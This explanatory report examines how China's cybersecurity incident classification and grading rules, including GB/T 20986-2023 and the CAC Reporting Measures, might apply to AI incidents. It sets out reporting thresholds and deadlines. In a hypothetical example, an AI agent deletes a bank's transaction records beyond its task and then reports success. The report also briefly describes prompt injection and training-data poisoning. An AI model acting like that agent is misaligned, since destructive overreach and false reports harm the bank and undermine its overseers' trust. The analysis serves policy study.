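# Grading AI Safety Incidents with China's Cybersecurity Incident Standards

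## What would it mean to grade an AI incident in China?

In China, companies and officials grade cybersecurity incidents on a four-level scale, from most to least severe: particularly major (特别重大), major (重大), relatively major (较大) and general (一般). The same four terms apply to floods, mine accidents and epidemics, because the scale is part of the country's general system for emergencies. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a guide that applies the scale to generative AI services such as chatbots and image generators. For now, grading an AI incident in China therefore means treating it as a kind of cybersecurity incident and assessing how much harm it has done.

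### What a grade decides

Classification (分类) sorts an incident by type, for example network attack or data security. Grading (分级) ranks it by severity. Neither determines the other. Stealing a hospital's patient records and stealing a bakery's mailing list are the same type of incident, but they will probably get very different grades. A national standard, GB/T 20986-2023, defines both the types and the grades.

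Article 55 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), adopted in 2016 and amended in October 2025, requires authorities' emergency plans for cybersecurity incidents to grade those incidents and set out a response for each grade. The grades must reflect how much harm an incident has done and how widely its effects have spread, among other factors. This wording suggests consequence-based grading, which ranks an event by the harm it has done, not the harm it could have done.

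In practice, an incident's grade first determines who must be told about it and how soon. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures (the Reporting Measures), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, brought into force on 1 November 2025, set deadlines for incidents graded relatively major or above. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, have one hour to notify the department responsible for them and the police. Most other operators have four hours to notify the provincial office of the CAC. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, an English translation of the Measures, also lists a two-hour deadline for bodies under central government agencies. Incidents at the top two grades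 must then be reported to the national CAC, within half an hour if critical infrastructure is involved and within an hour otherwise.

Suppose that a private chatbot company in Hangzhou discovers a leak of user conversations. If its staff grade the leak as general, the Measures don't require a report. If they grade it as relatively major, they must report it to the provincial CAC within four hours. If they grade it as major, the report should reach the national CAC within about five hours. The company makes the first judgement itself, so it initially decides whether it has to report. It faces a heavier penalty if it reports late or falsely and so causes significant harm. If it took proper precautions and reported on time, it may get a lighter penalty or none.

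(English names for the grades vary, and the variation can mislead. China Law Library translates the three reportable grades as "major, critical or significantly critical", so its "major" is 较大, relatively major, and not 重大.)

The grade also helps determine who leads the response. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan (main text in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*). The plan groups cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents with industrial accidents, oil spills and nuclear accidents. As a rule, provincial authorities lead the response to a particularly major or major emergency, city authorities to a relatively major one and county authorities to a general one. For particularly major emergencies, the central leadership makes the main decisions and a national-level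 investigation follows.

The plan gives officials some discretion. They must immediately report any event that may become major or particularly major, whatever its current grade, and they should raise the response level without hesitation for improbable but extreme events. The plan also has four colour-coded warning levels, from blue to red, which are separate from its four incident grades and depend on how urgent a threat is and how much harm it may do.

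The plan mentions AI once, as "人工智能安全" (AI safety or security), in a list of things that authorities should monitor. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, weather, traffic and unusual movements in finance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) interprets AI's place beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. That may be right, but the list is too broad to prove it, and AI is missing from the part of the plan that names the types of emergency and provides for their grades. The plan therefore leaves open what kind of emergency an AI event would be.

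### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is one of the two bodies that matter most here. It coordinates cybersecurity work under Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law and, under its Party name, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, coordinates the handling of cybersecurity emergencies under the national plan. It is also the main regulator of generative AI. Zhang and colleagues explain that interim measures it issued in 2023 require providers whose public services could sway opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

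TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. It cannot fine anyone, and its influence comes from writing the documents that companies and regulators work from. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it "China's most influential AI standards body". It publishes technical standards and an AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that it has revised every year since 2024. The third edition came out in September 2026. TC260 wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

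That guidance makes TC260 useful to the CAC. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to follow its generative AI rules with more binding law, and instead keeps its influence over the field through TC260's yearly updates. Incident grading fits this pattern because the binding rule covers all network operators, while the document written for AI is guidance.

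### Which documents bind

Some kinds of Chinese texts on AI incidents matter more than others. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency such as the CAC | Binding, within the laws it carries out | Reporting Measures |
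| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | Standards that key network equipment must meet before sale |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a binding rule takes it up | GB/T 20986-2023 |
| Practice guide | TC260 | Voluntary | Generative AI Response Guide |

GB stands for *guobiao*, "national standard", and the T for *tuijian*, "recommended". The T matters legally because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators and suppliers to follow the mandatory requirements of national standards, but doesn't require them to follow recommended standards.

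GB/T 20986-2023 is only a recommended standard, but it gained force, with its text unchanged, when the CAC built the Reporting Measures on it. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a Chinese law firm's guide for companies, points out that the Measures explicitly adopt the standard's grading framework. A company could ignore the standard in 2024 without breaking any rule, but one that ignores its grades now may miss a legal deadline.

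Technical documents can also become national standards over time. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. A draft national standard followed in May, and by April 2025 the requirements had become a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The Generative AI Response Guide, the September 2025 guide on emergency response, could also become a recommended national standard, though the authorities are not obliged to make it one.

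Even then, compliance would be uncertain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), which translates many of these texts, doubts how far Chinese companies will heed the generative AI standards as they rush to release new models. It also found that the authorities often delay publishing the full text of new standards for months, which makes the standards hard to follow and hard for outsiders to judge.

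### One word for safety and security

Language partly explains why a cybersecurity committee writes the rules for AI accidents in China. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety", which in English usually concerns accidents and unforeseen failures, and "security", which usually concerns deliberate attack. Cybersecurity is 网络安全, literally "network *anquan*", and 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security.

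The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. GB/T 45654-2025 has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it. CSET's translation of the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), mostly uses "safety" because, according to a translators' note, the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with abuse or sabotage. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses both translations, with "Safety" in the English title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's English name.

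A committee responsible for network *anquan* can thus take up AI *anquan* without seeming to leave its subject. Its authority comes from its place in the standards system and the CAC's backing, not from the word itself. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law also added an article on AI, which commits the state to stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, noted in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the article creates no new binding duties for developers.

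The shared word can also obscure a difference between security incidents and safety failures. An investigator of a security incident looks for an intruder, a weakness and a loss, but a safety failure may not involve an intruder.

### Three kinds of AI event

Three kinds of event test the Chinese scheme hardest.

A behavioural failure occurs when an AI system does something harmful or unauthorised that no attacker or user asked for. For example, a bank tells an AI agent to clear out old files, and the agent deletes a month of transaction records and then reports that the job went well.

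Misuse occurs when a person uses a working AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might clone a factory owner's voice with an ordinary speech model and persuade the accountant to transfer two million yuan.

A dangerous-capability discovery is a finding, usually from testing, that a model could enable serious harm that has not yet occurred. For example, a laboratory's testers might learn, a week before release, that their new model can guide a novice through producing a nerve agent.

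Nobody has yet come to harm in the last case, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has a separate term for such cases. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. "Use" includes misuse, and the harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal rights, or property, communities and the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such an incident, and near misses count as hazards. The bank's lost records and the cloned voice would therefore be incidents, and the nerve-agent finding would be a hazard if harm could plausibly follow from it. If a colleague had stopped the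 bank's agent in time, that event would also have been a hazard.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July of that year. The choice of definition matters to regulators because it can determine whether a duty to report "incidents" covers near misses.

Chinese officials designed their scheme around problems other than AI. An earlier national plan for cybersecurity emergencies, from June 2017, already had four levels and sorted incidents into six categories. A global ransomware attack had hit China the month before. Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017) lists cyber attacks and "pernicious procedural incidents", meaning malicious software, among the categories. According to Beijing Review, the plan's top level covered incidents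 that could paralyse many important systems, or that could cause the loss or falsification of state secrets and threaten national security and social stability.

The current rules have the same focus. In China Law Library's translation of the Reporting Measures, an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or data and has an adverse effect on the country, society or the economy. The bank's agent damaged data, though nobody broke in. The fraudster's speech model worked as its makers intended, and the harm was a company's loss of money. In the laboratory case, no system or data has been harmed.

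Microsoft warns that if a classification system has no categories for new AI harms, the people sorting incidents will put them under "other" and lose the information. Severity also depends heavily on context, according to Microsoft. For example, a wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer about trivia. In China, a poor fit would also have legal effects, because an event that matches no type or gets too low a grade may never reach the regulator. The question is whether categories and grades designed for intrusions and leaks can also cover AI systems that misbehave, working systems that people misuse, and dangers found before they cause harm.

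## What types of cybersecurity incident does GB/T 20986-2023 recognise?

GB/T 20986-2023 sorts cybersecurity incidents into ten categories, from malicious programs to natural disasters, with 76 subcategories in total. A few subcategories could already cover things that happen to an AI system, such as tampering with its training data. But an event must first meet the standard's definition of a cybersecurity incident, which centres on damage to networks, systems and data.

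### The definition

Clause 3.4 defines an incident by its cause, what it harms and its wider effect. Beijing's draft *Preparation Guidelines for Government Departments' Information Security Emergency Plans* (2025), a local standard, quotes the clause in full. It has three parts:

- Cause: human action, an attack on a network, a vulnerability in a network, a defect or fault in software or hardware, force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), or another factor.
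- Harm: damage to networks and information systems, or to the data and business applications in them.
- Effect: a negative impact on the country, society or the economy.

The CAC used the same definition in the binding Reporting Measures, as the translation in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) shows.

The list of causes is open-ended, and none of them requires malice. A clerk who deletes a database by mistake, a worn-out disk and a flood in a server room can all cause an incident.

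The harm requirement is stricter, though it can cover much of an AI system. *GB/T 20986-2023* (2023) defines an information system as a collection of applications, services, information technology assets or other components that process information. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. By these definitions, a chatbot service is an information system, and its training data, its users' conversations and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are data. If someone steals or corrupts them, the harm is of the kind the standard requires. But if the chatbot works normally and gives a user dangerous medical advice, it is hard to say which network, system, data or business application has been harmed.

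An incident apparently needs both the harm and the wider effect. The Chinese text puts only a comma between the two conditions, but Morgan Lewis and DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) both translate it with "and". (The text also lists country, society and economy without a conjunction. It would make little sense to require an effect on all three, because few incidents short of a national crisis would qualify.)

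The standard's first version, *GB/Z 20986-2007* (2007), was looser, covering events that harmed an information system *or* had a negative effect on society. The "or" was dropped before the 2023 revision. The definition in China University of Mining and Technology's emergency plan, which follows the national cybersecurity emergency plan, omits it and adds data to the things an incident can harm. The 2023 definition then added business applications, the country and the economy.

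The missing "or" matters for AI. Suppose someone uses an ordinary image generator to fake pictures of a burst dam, and a city panics. The effect on society could have been enough to meet the 2007 definition, but the current one would also require proof of harm to a network, a system, data or a business application.

It is less clear how large the wider effect must be. The Beijing draft suggests a low threshold, because it gives its lowest national grade, "general", even to some incidents that harm a particular person or organisation but have almost no effect on national security, social order, the economy or the public interest. However, the comparison is imperfect because the draft grades "information security incidents", a looser term that includes events that may harm an organisation's assets.

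### The ten categories

The Beijing draft lists the ten categories and their subcategories in a sample emergency plan for an unnamed city bureau. The national standard's foreword describes the changes from the 2007 version, and the new names and totals match Beijing's list. The only visible difference is that Beijing has "WAN hijacking" where the foreword has "WLAN hijacking". Beijing's version is probably a typo, since the standard also added WLAN (wireless local area network) to its list of abbreviations.

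The table gives the number of subcategories in each version. Nearly every total includes a residual "other" subcategory.

| Category | Subcategories in 2023 | Examples | Subcategories in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious program (恶意程序) | 10 | Virus, ransomware, cryptocurrency-mining malware | 7 |
| Network attack (网络攻击) | 21 | Phishing, denial of service, supply-chain attack | 7 |
| Data security (数据安全) | 12 | Leak, theft, data poisoning, privacy violation | 6, as "information destruction" |
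| Information content (信息内容安全) | 8 | False information, pornography, online fraud | 4 |
| Equipment and facility fault (设备设施故障) | 5 | Technical fault, physical damage | 4 |
| Improper operation (违规操作) | 9 | Abuse of permissions, operating error, copyright violation | New category |
| Security hazard (安全隐患) | 3 | Network vulnerability, configuration flaw | New category |
| Abnormal behaviour (异常行为) | 3 | Abnormal access, abnormal traffic | New category |
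| Force majeure (不可抗力) | 5 | Natural disaster, public health emergency | None, as "disaster" |
| Other (其他) | None | Anything that fits nowhere else | None |

The network attack category grew the most. The 2007 version already covered phishing, denial of service (overwhelming a system until it stops working) and scanning a network for weaknesses. The revision added 14 subcategories, including credential attacks, which target passwords and other login methods, and supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a supplier's product. It also added advanced persistent threats, which are long, covert intrusions, usually by well-resourced groups. GB/T 37027-2025, a companion standard listed in SESEC's *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), sets criteria for identifying both network attacks and network attack incidents. Its title lists the two separately, which makes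 sense because a firewall may stop an attack before it does any harm.

GB/T 20986-2023 renames the "information destruction" category "data security". It keeps tampering, impersonation, leaks, theft and loss, and adds six subcategories: social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), interception, location detection, poisoning, abuse and privacy violation. Several of the new subcategories cover incidents that leave the data intact. For example, a company that sells its customers' location histories may violate their privacy without destroying any data.

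The information-content category concerns what people publish. In 2007 its subcategories were unlawful content, hyping sensitive public debates, and organising or inciting rallies and marches. The 2023 subcategories are reactionary propaganda, promoting violence and terrorism, pornography, false information, infringement of rights, spam and online fraud. Both versions also include a catch-all subcategory. Local bodies may handle such incidents separately. Cangxi County's trial emergency plan (2023), from Sichuan province, lists content incidents as a type of cybersecurity incident but leaves the response to a special plan. China University of Mining and Technology also handles them under other rules.

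The equipment and facility faults category covers breakdowns. Force majeure covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" events, which in Chinese emergency law means threats to public order. The 2007 disaster category simply listed examples, including floods, typhoons, terrorist attacks and war.

### What the new categories changed

The 2023 revision added three categories. One is improper operation, which covers incidents where people break the rules or make mistakes. Its subcategories include abuse of permissions, forged permissions, deliberate violations, operating errors and unauthorised use of resources. The 2007 version treated some of this conduct as equipment faults. For example, it put an employee accidentally disabling a server in the same "man-made" damage subcategory as a thief stealing the hardware. The new category lets an investigator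 record that the equipment was fine and a person misused it.

Abnormal behaviour covers unusual access and unusual traffic. If someone uses an accountant's login to download engineering files at three in the morning, the security team may not know for days whether the accountant is working late or an intruder has the password. The team can record this as abnormal behaviour before it knows the cause.

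A security-hazard incident (安全隐患事件) is a vulnerability or a flawed configuration. Under the 2007 list, a software flaw counted as an incident only when somebody exploited it, although the definition of a network attack did include attacks that posed a potential danger to a system's operation. The 2023 list also covers flaws that nobody has exploited, so security-hazard incidents are the obvious category to examine for dangerous AI capabilities that have not yet caused harm.

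Yet an unexploited flaw doesn't easily meet the standard's definition. Clause 3.4 treats a vulnerability as a possible *cause* of an incident and still requires both harm and a negative effect. The content category has a similar problem, because a false rumour can frighten a city without damaging any computer. That was enough under the 2007 definition, which required harm "or" a negative effect, but apparently isn't now. The drafters still enlarged the content category, so they probably didn't intend the definition to exclude everything that leaves systems undamaged.

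A company could therefore find its event in the list of categories and still doubt that the event counts as an incident. The definition probably carries more legal weight than the list, because it also appears in the Reporting Measures.

### When an incident fits two categories

The sample plan in the Beijing draft classifies incidents by cause, threat, attack method and resulting harm, considered together. GB/Z 20986-2007 used cause, manifestation and result. The foreword to GB/T 20986-2023 lists a change in the wording of the classification method. The sample plan's four criteria may reflect that change, though the main text of the Beijing draft still uses the three from 2007.

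Neither set of criteria produces mutually exclusive categories. "Ransomware" describes a tool, "denial of service" a method, "data leak" a result, "natural disaster" a cause and "abnormal traffic" a symptom. If a nurse opens a fraudulent email, and the attackers copy the hospital's patient records and then encrypt the originals, the hospital has suffered phishing, data theft and ransomware, which belong to three different categories.

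The 2007 version has no general rule for choosing between categories, but it has some partial remedies:

- A "blended attack" subcategory covers malicious programs that combine features of several types, or several programs that work together, such as a worm that installs a Trojan horse (a harmful program in disguise).
- Some definitions exclude their neighbours. An attack on a vulnerability, for example, belongs to that subcategory only if it is neither a denial-of-service attack nor a backdoor attack.
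- Residual subcategories take whatever the named ones leave out.

These help most within a single category. They don't settle whether the hospital's case is mainly about malicious software or about data.

The Beijing draft doesn't settle it either. It allows departments to merge or subdivide categories to suit their work. It lists web page tampering, domain hijacking (redirecting a web address to another site) and hidden links as separate subcategories, but its sample plan for web page tampering treats the other two as forms of tampering. The 2007 version of the standard gave web page tampering as an example of altered information, in what is now the data category, whereas the 2023 version lists it as a network attack.

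Some of this overlap is hard to avoid, because staff often have to respond before they know what has happened. The first step in Beijing's manual for web page tampering is to check whether anyone has altered the page, since a hijacked address can make an untouched site look defaced.

Software can make the choice of incident type even cruder. *Technical Requirements for Critical Information Infrastructure Security Monitoring and Warning Products* (2024), a voluntary standard from a Chinese association, includes a data format for recording incidents. The format takes its four severity levels from GB/T 20986, but its incident type codes are "unknown", "attack", "blacklist", "outbound connection", "weak password" and one for malformed network packets. It explicitly allows up to 20 attacker addresses per incident but does not explicitly allow more than one type. Elsewhere the document still uses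 the 2007 name "information destruction", about six months after the new standard took effect.

The reporting duty depends on an incident's grade, so the type matters more for statistics and for choosing a response plan. The 2023 standard includes an annex of classification codes to make reporting and analysis easier. If two hospitals suffer the same kind of attack and one codes it as ransomware while the other codes it as data theft, officials who count the codes will see two different problems.

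### Subcategories that could describe AI incidents

Data poisoning is the clearest match. Of the subcategories that the 2023 foreword lists as new, it is the only one whose usual meaning depends on machine learning. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *data poisoning*, defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) says that attackers inject malicious samples during training, which can degrade a model's performance or change its behaviour. For example, an attacker might add doctored photographs to the training data for a car's vision system so that it fails to recognise a stop sign with a certain sticker on it. The attack takes place during training, but it may go unnoticed until the car misses a stop sign months later.

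Other subcategories apply unchanged to AI systems because those systems run on ordinary computers and networks. It is data theft if an intruder copies a model's weights, and a data leak if a chatbot shows one customer another customer's conversation. A flood of requests that makes a model unavailable could count as denial of service, and a supply-chain attack could involve a tampered model that a company downloads and builds into its product. Stealing the key to a company's AI account could count as a credential attack.

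The technical fault category may cover more of the model's own failures. The closest subcategory in the 2007 version covered natural hardware failures, design defects in hardware or software, and problems caused by changes in the operating environment. A faulty update that makes a translation model produce nonsense could plausibly fit. A wrong answer is less obviously evidence of a "design defect", since even a good model gives some wrong answers.

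Prompt injection is another uncertain case. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads the text follows them. This resembles exploiting a vulnerability, which the 2007 version described as using flaws in a system's configuration, protocols or programs. But the weakness may lie in how the model learned to treat text rather than in any particular line of code.

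The content subcategories, which include false information, online fraud and infringement of rights, could describe some of what people do with AI systems. An AI agent might also abuse permissions or use resources without authorisation, but neighbouring subcategories, such as operating errors and a person's denial of their own actions, suggest that the subcategories for these acts were meant for human staff.

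## How do Chinese rules decide how severe an incident is?

Chinese rules grade an incident mainly by how important the affected system is, how much damage the incident does and how much it harms society. Since November 2025, a binding rule has set numerical thresholds for these factors, such as hours of outage, people affected and yuan lost. An incident gets the highest grade for which it meets at least one threshold. A company can therefore often grade an incident from a few counts, but open-ended clauses also allow a high grade for an incident that meets none of the thresholds.

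### The standard's three factors

Chapter 6 of GB/T 20986-2023 covers grading. The Beijing draft names three main factors: how important the information system is, how much loss the system suffers and how much the incident affects society. The draft lets city departments adapt the Chapter 6 grades to their own work.

In the draft's sample plan for a city bureau, an incident's grade depends partly on how important the affected system is. Chinese operators already rank their systems under the multi-level protection scheme (等级保护), in which a higher level means that a failure would do more harm. An outage that disrupts business is a general incident if it lasts up to two hours on a level-two system, but only up to 30 minutes on a level-three system. A one-hour outage of this kind would therefore be a general incident for a level-two parking-permit website but would exceed that grade for a level-three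 benefits-payment system.

The effect on society can depend on timing. If someone defaces the bureau's web page with reactionary slogans outside a "sensitive period", the plan classifies it as a general incident. The same act during a major political meeting would presumably get a higher grade. The plan also adds a fifth grade, minor (较小), for small incidents that the bureau handles alone, and leaves the top three grades to the city's emergency plan.

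In Morgan Lewis' translation of the CAC's Grading Guide, the annex to the Reporting Measures, each of the top three grades lists damage to "important" networks and information systems first. Widespread paralysis makes an incident particularly major, a long outage or partial paralysis makes it major, and an interruption that significantly reduces efficiency makes it relatively major. Even the total failure of an unimportant system doesn't meet these criteria. But an incident can also reach the top three grades through the loss of data or a threat to society, even if every system keeps running.

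An incident's severity therefore depends on its most severe effect, and several moderate effects don't add up to a severe one. If a leak exposes 900,000 people's information and costs a company 4.9 million yuan, each figure falls just short of its own threshold for "relatively major", and the two together don't raise the incident to that level.

### How the factors became a binding rule

The CAC opened a draft of the Reporting Measures for consultation on 8 December 2023 and adopted the final version on 11 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures*. Under the final version, network operators that learn of an incident must assess it against the Grading Guide to find out whether they have to report it.

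According to China Law Library's translation, the Measures state that the Guide is based on GB/T 20986-2023. The CAC was slightly more precise in a question-and-answer document, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), explaining that it had drawn up the Guide "with reference to" (参照) the standard and had set quantitative indicators for the four grades by listing a limited number of cases. Companies are therefore bound by the Guide, which is an annex to the Measures, and would have to follow it rather than the standard if the two pointed to different grades.

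The duty applies to network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Zhong Lun points out that "network" in Chinese law means almost any system of computers that collects, stores, transmits or processes information. A chatbot company is clearly an operator, although none of the Measures' 14 articles mentions AI.

### The thresholds

The Guide describes each of the top three grades in general terms and lists conditions that "generally" put an incident in that grade. Meeting one condition is enough. The table gives the minimum figure for each grade, so a leak that affects exactly 1 million people is relatively major.

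| Effect of the incident | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key government or news websites are inaccessible | 24 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Critical information infrastructure stops completely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of the population whose daily life suffers | 50% of a province | 50% of a city | 30% of a city |
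| People whose utilities, transport, medical care or shopping suffer | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | 100 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Harmful content stays on a hacked site's homepage | 6 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Harmful content stays on another page | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
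| Reposts of the harmful content on social platforms | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Views or clicks | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Translations differ on how many people with disrupted services make an incident major. Morgan Lewis gives 10 million as the threshold for both major and particularly major, which can't be right, because every incident that reached the major threshold would already be particularly major. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026), Yang's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), and the Chinese text of the CAC's 2023 draft of the Guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, all give 1 million for major.

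The leak threshold is based on the number of people affected, not the number of files, so a company that loses 50 conversations from one user has leaked one person's information. A leaked email address and a leaked conversation about suicide count equally, even though one is far more sensitive. The Beijing draft's sample plan is stricter about sensitive information. It limits the general grade to leaks affecting fewer than 1 million people, or fewer than 100,000 if the information is sensitive.

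The content thresholds are low by comparison. A hacked news page is graded relatively major once it gets 10,000 views, the same grade as a leak that affects a million people. The Guide also lets cyberspace authorities and police at provincial level or above decide, without counting, that content has spread widely enough. However, these thresholds apply only when someone has attacked and tampered with a website or platform, so a false story that spreads from an ordinary user's account doesn't meet them, no matter how many views it gets.

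The Guide doesn't specify whose "direct" economic losses count. The text doesn't exclude customers' losses, such as 6 million yuan lost when a bank's systems fail. The word "direct" probably does exclude less immediate costs, such as a fall in the bank's share price.

The table omits the conditions on core data and important data, two categories that China's Data Security Law protects because their misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Core data is the more sensitive of the two. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) interprets the Guide to mean that any leak or theft of important data is at least relatively major, and any loss or theft of core data is at least major. In the translations by Morgan Lewis and Yang, the leak must also pose a sufficiently serious threat to national security and social stability. Mayer Brown's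 interpretation has more support for core data, which appears only in the top two grades. It is also safer for a company to follow, since few could show within hours that a theft of important data was harmless.

### What changed after the 2023 draft

The final Guide kept the draft's thresholds for leaked personal information, economic loss and the spread of harmful content, but changed those for critical infrastructure and the share of the population affected.

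| Effect of the incident | Grade | 2023 draft | Final Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | Major | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| | Relatively major | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | Major | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| | Relatively major | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Share of the population affected | Particularly major | 30% of a province | 50% of a province |
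| | Major | 30% of a city | 50% of a city |
| | Relatively major | 10% of a city | 30% of a city |

The infrastructure thresholds became much stricter after the draft. If a power company's control system stops for 15 minutes, that now counts as a relatively major incident, which it wouldn't have under the draft's outage limits.

The final version has looser population thresholds than the draft, but this probably makes little difference. In a city of 4 million people, 30% of the population is 1.2 million, and an incident that disrupts services for 100,000 people already counts as relatively major. The percentage matters mainly in small cities, or when an incident disrupts daily life in a way the list of services doesn't cover. The draft listed water, electricity, gas, oil, heating and transport, and the final version added medical care and shopping.

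The CAC also replaced the draft's definition of an incident with the broader one in clause 3.4 of the national standard, GB/T 20986-2023. The consultancy Protiviti, in *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》— 运营者应对建议* (2024), summarises the draft definition as covering events that harm networks, information systems or data and have a negative effect on society. The standard therefore influenced who has to report as well as how they grade incidents.

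The draft Guide listed the loss or theft of state secrets among the circumstances that could put an incident in any of the top three grades. The final Guide refers instead to core data, important data and personal information, and the Measures leave incidents involving state secrets to separate rules.

### A worked example: a chatbot company's leak

Suppose a private chatbot company in Chengdu finds that an intruder has copied its user database, which holds the names, phone numbers and conversations of 12 million people. The company expects to spend 6 million yuan on repairs and refunds, all of which counts as direct loss.

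The loss is between 5 million and 20 million yuan, which on its own would make the incident relatively major. The leak affects between 10 million and 100 million people, which meets the threshold for a major incident. PwC explains that an incident that meets thresholds in several grades gets the highest of them, so this one is major. The Guide likewise defines a relatively major incident as one that meets that grade's conditions and "falls short of a major cybersecurity incident".

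The higher grade requires the CAC's Sichuan office to pass the report to the national CAC, but the company's deadline is still four hours.

The hard part for the company is getting the count right in time. After three hours, its engineers may have confirmed only that the intruder copied a table with data on 800,000 people. The leak would be graded general on that figure alone, and the company wouldn't have to report it. If the engineers find the other tables the next day, the company will need to explain why it didn't report earlier. Estimating high would be safer, because the Measures allow an operator to send an incomplete report and correct it later.

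### Incidents that the numbers miss

The Guide sets no threshold for deaths or injuries that would make an incident relatively major, major or particularly major, and the 2023 draft didn't either. The Guide does count people who lose a service or whose data leaks.

This can matter even in an ordinary cyberattack. Suppose that ransomware shuts a small hospital's emergency department for a night, and three patients die on the way to another hospital. If the authorities have designated the hospital's system as critical information infrastructure, ten minutes of complete outage is enough to make the incident relatively major. If they haven't, and the hospital serves fewer than 100,000 people and repairs cost 2 million yuan, the incident may not reach any of the numerical thresholds, despite the three deaths.

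The drafters probably had leaks, outages and hacked websites in mind, since these are the usual results of cyberattacks and are easy to count. Deaths from cyberattacks are rare, and it is often hard to prove that the attack caused them. Because of the omission, however, physical harm can affect an incident's grade only through the Guide's general clauses.

Each grade has a clause covering other cybersecurity incidents that threaten or affect national security, public order, the economy or the public interest. In the top grade, an incident must pose "a particularly serious threat" or have "a particularly severe impact". For major incidents the threat or impact must be "serious", and for relatively major ones "relatively serious". The general grade has no numerical thresholds and requires only "a certain threat" or "a certain impact".

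An official could reasonably decide that three deaths in a hospital have a serious impact on the public interest. But the Guide gives no examples of the difference between "relatively serious" and "serious", so another official could grade the same deaths differently. The hospital also has to make the first judgement itself, within hours and without a numerical threshold.

The word "threat" also leaves open whether an incident can get a high grade before it does any harm. The Chinese draft makes this harder to answer because it joins "poses a threat" and "causes an impact" with only a list comma, which could mean "and" or "or". Morgan Lewis translates it as "or", and PwC does the same for the "relatively major" and "general" grades.

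The phrase "other cybersecurity incidents" sets a firmer limit on the general clauses. They can raise the grade of an event that meets the definition in clause 3.4, but they don't apply to an event that doesn't harm networks, systems or data.

### Who must report, and how fast

The deadlines depend on the type of operator. In its question-and-answer document, the CAC gives them as upper limits and expects operators to report sooner if they can.

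| Operator | First report | Onward report, for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | 1 hour, to the department that oversees its protection and to the police | Half an hour, to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
| Central Party and government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours, to their own department's cyberspace office | 1 hour, to the national CAC |
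| All other operators | 4 hours, to the provincial CAC | 1 hour, to the national CAC |

Operators always have at least one hour to report an incident, even a particularly major one. Some press reports mistakenly said they had only 30 minutes to report the worst incidents. That is the deadline for the department that receives a report about critical infrastructure to pass it on.

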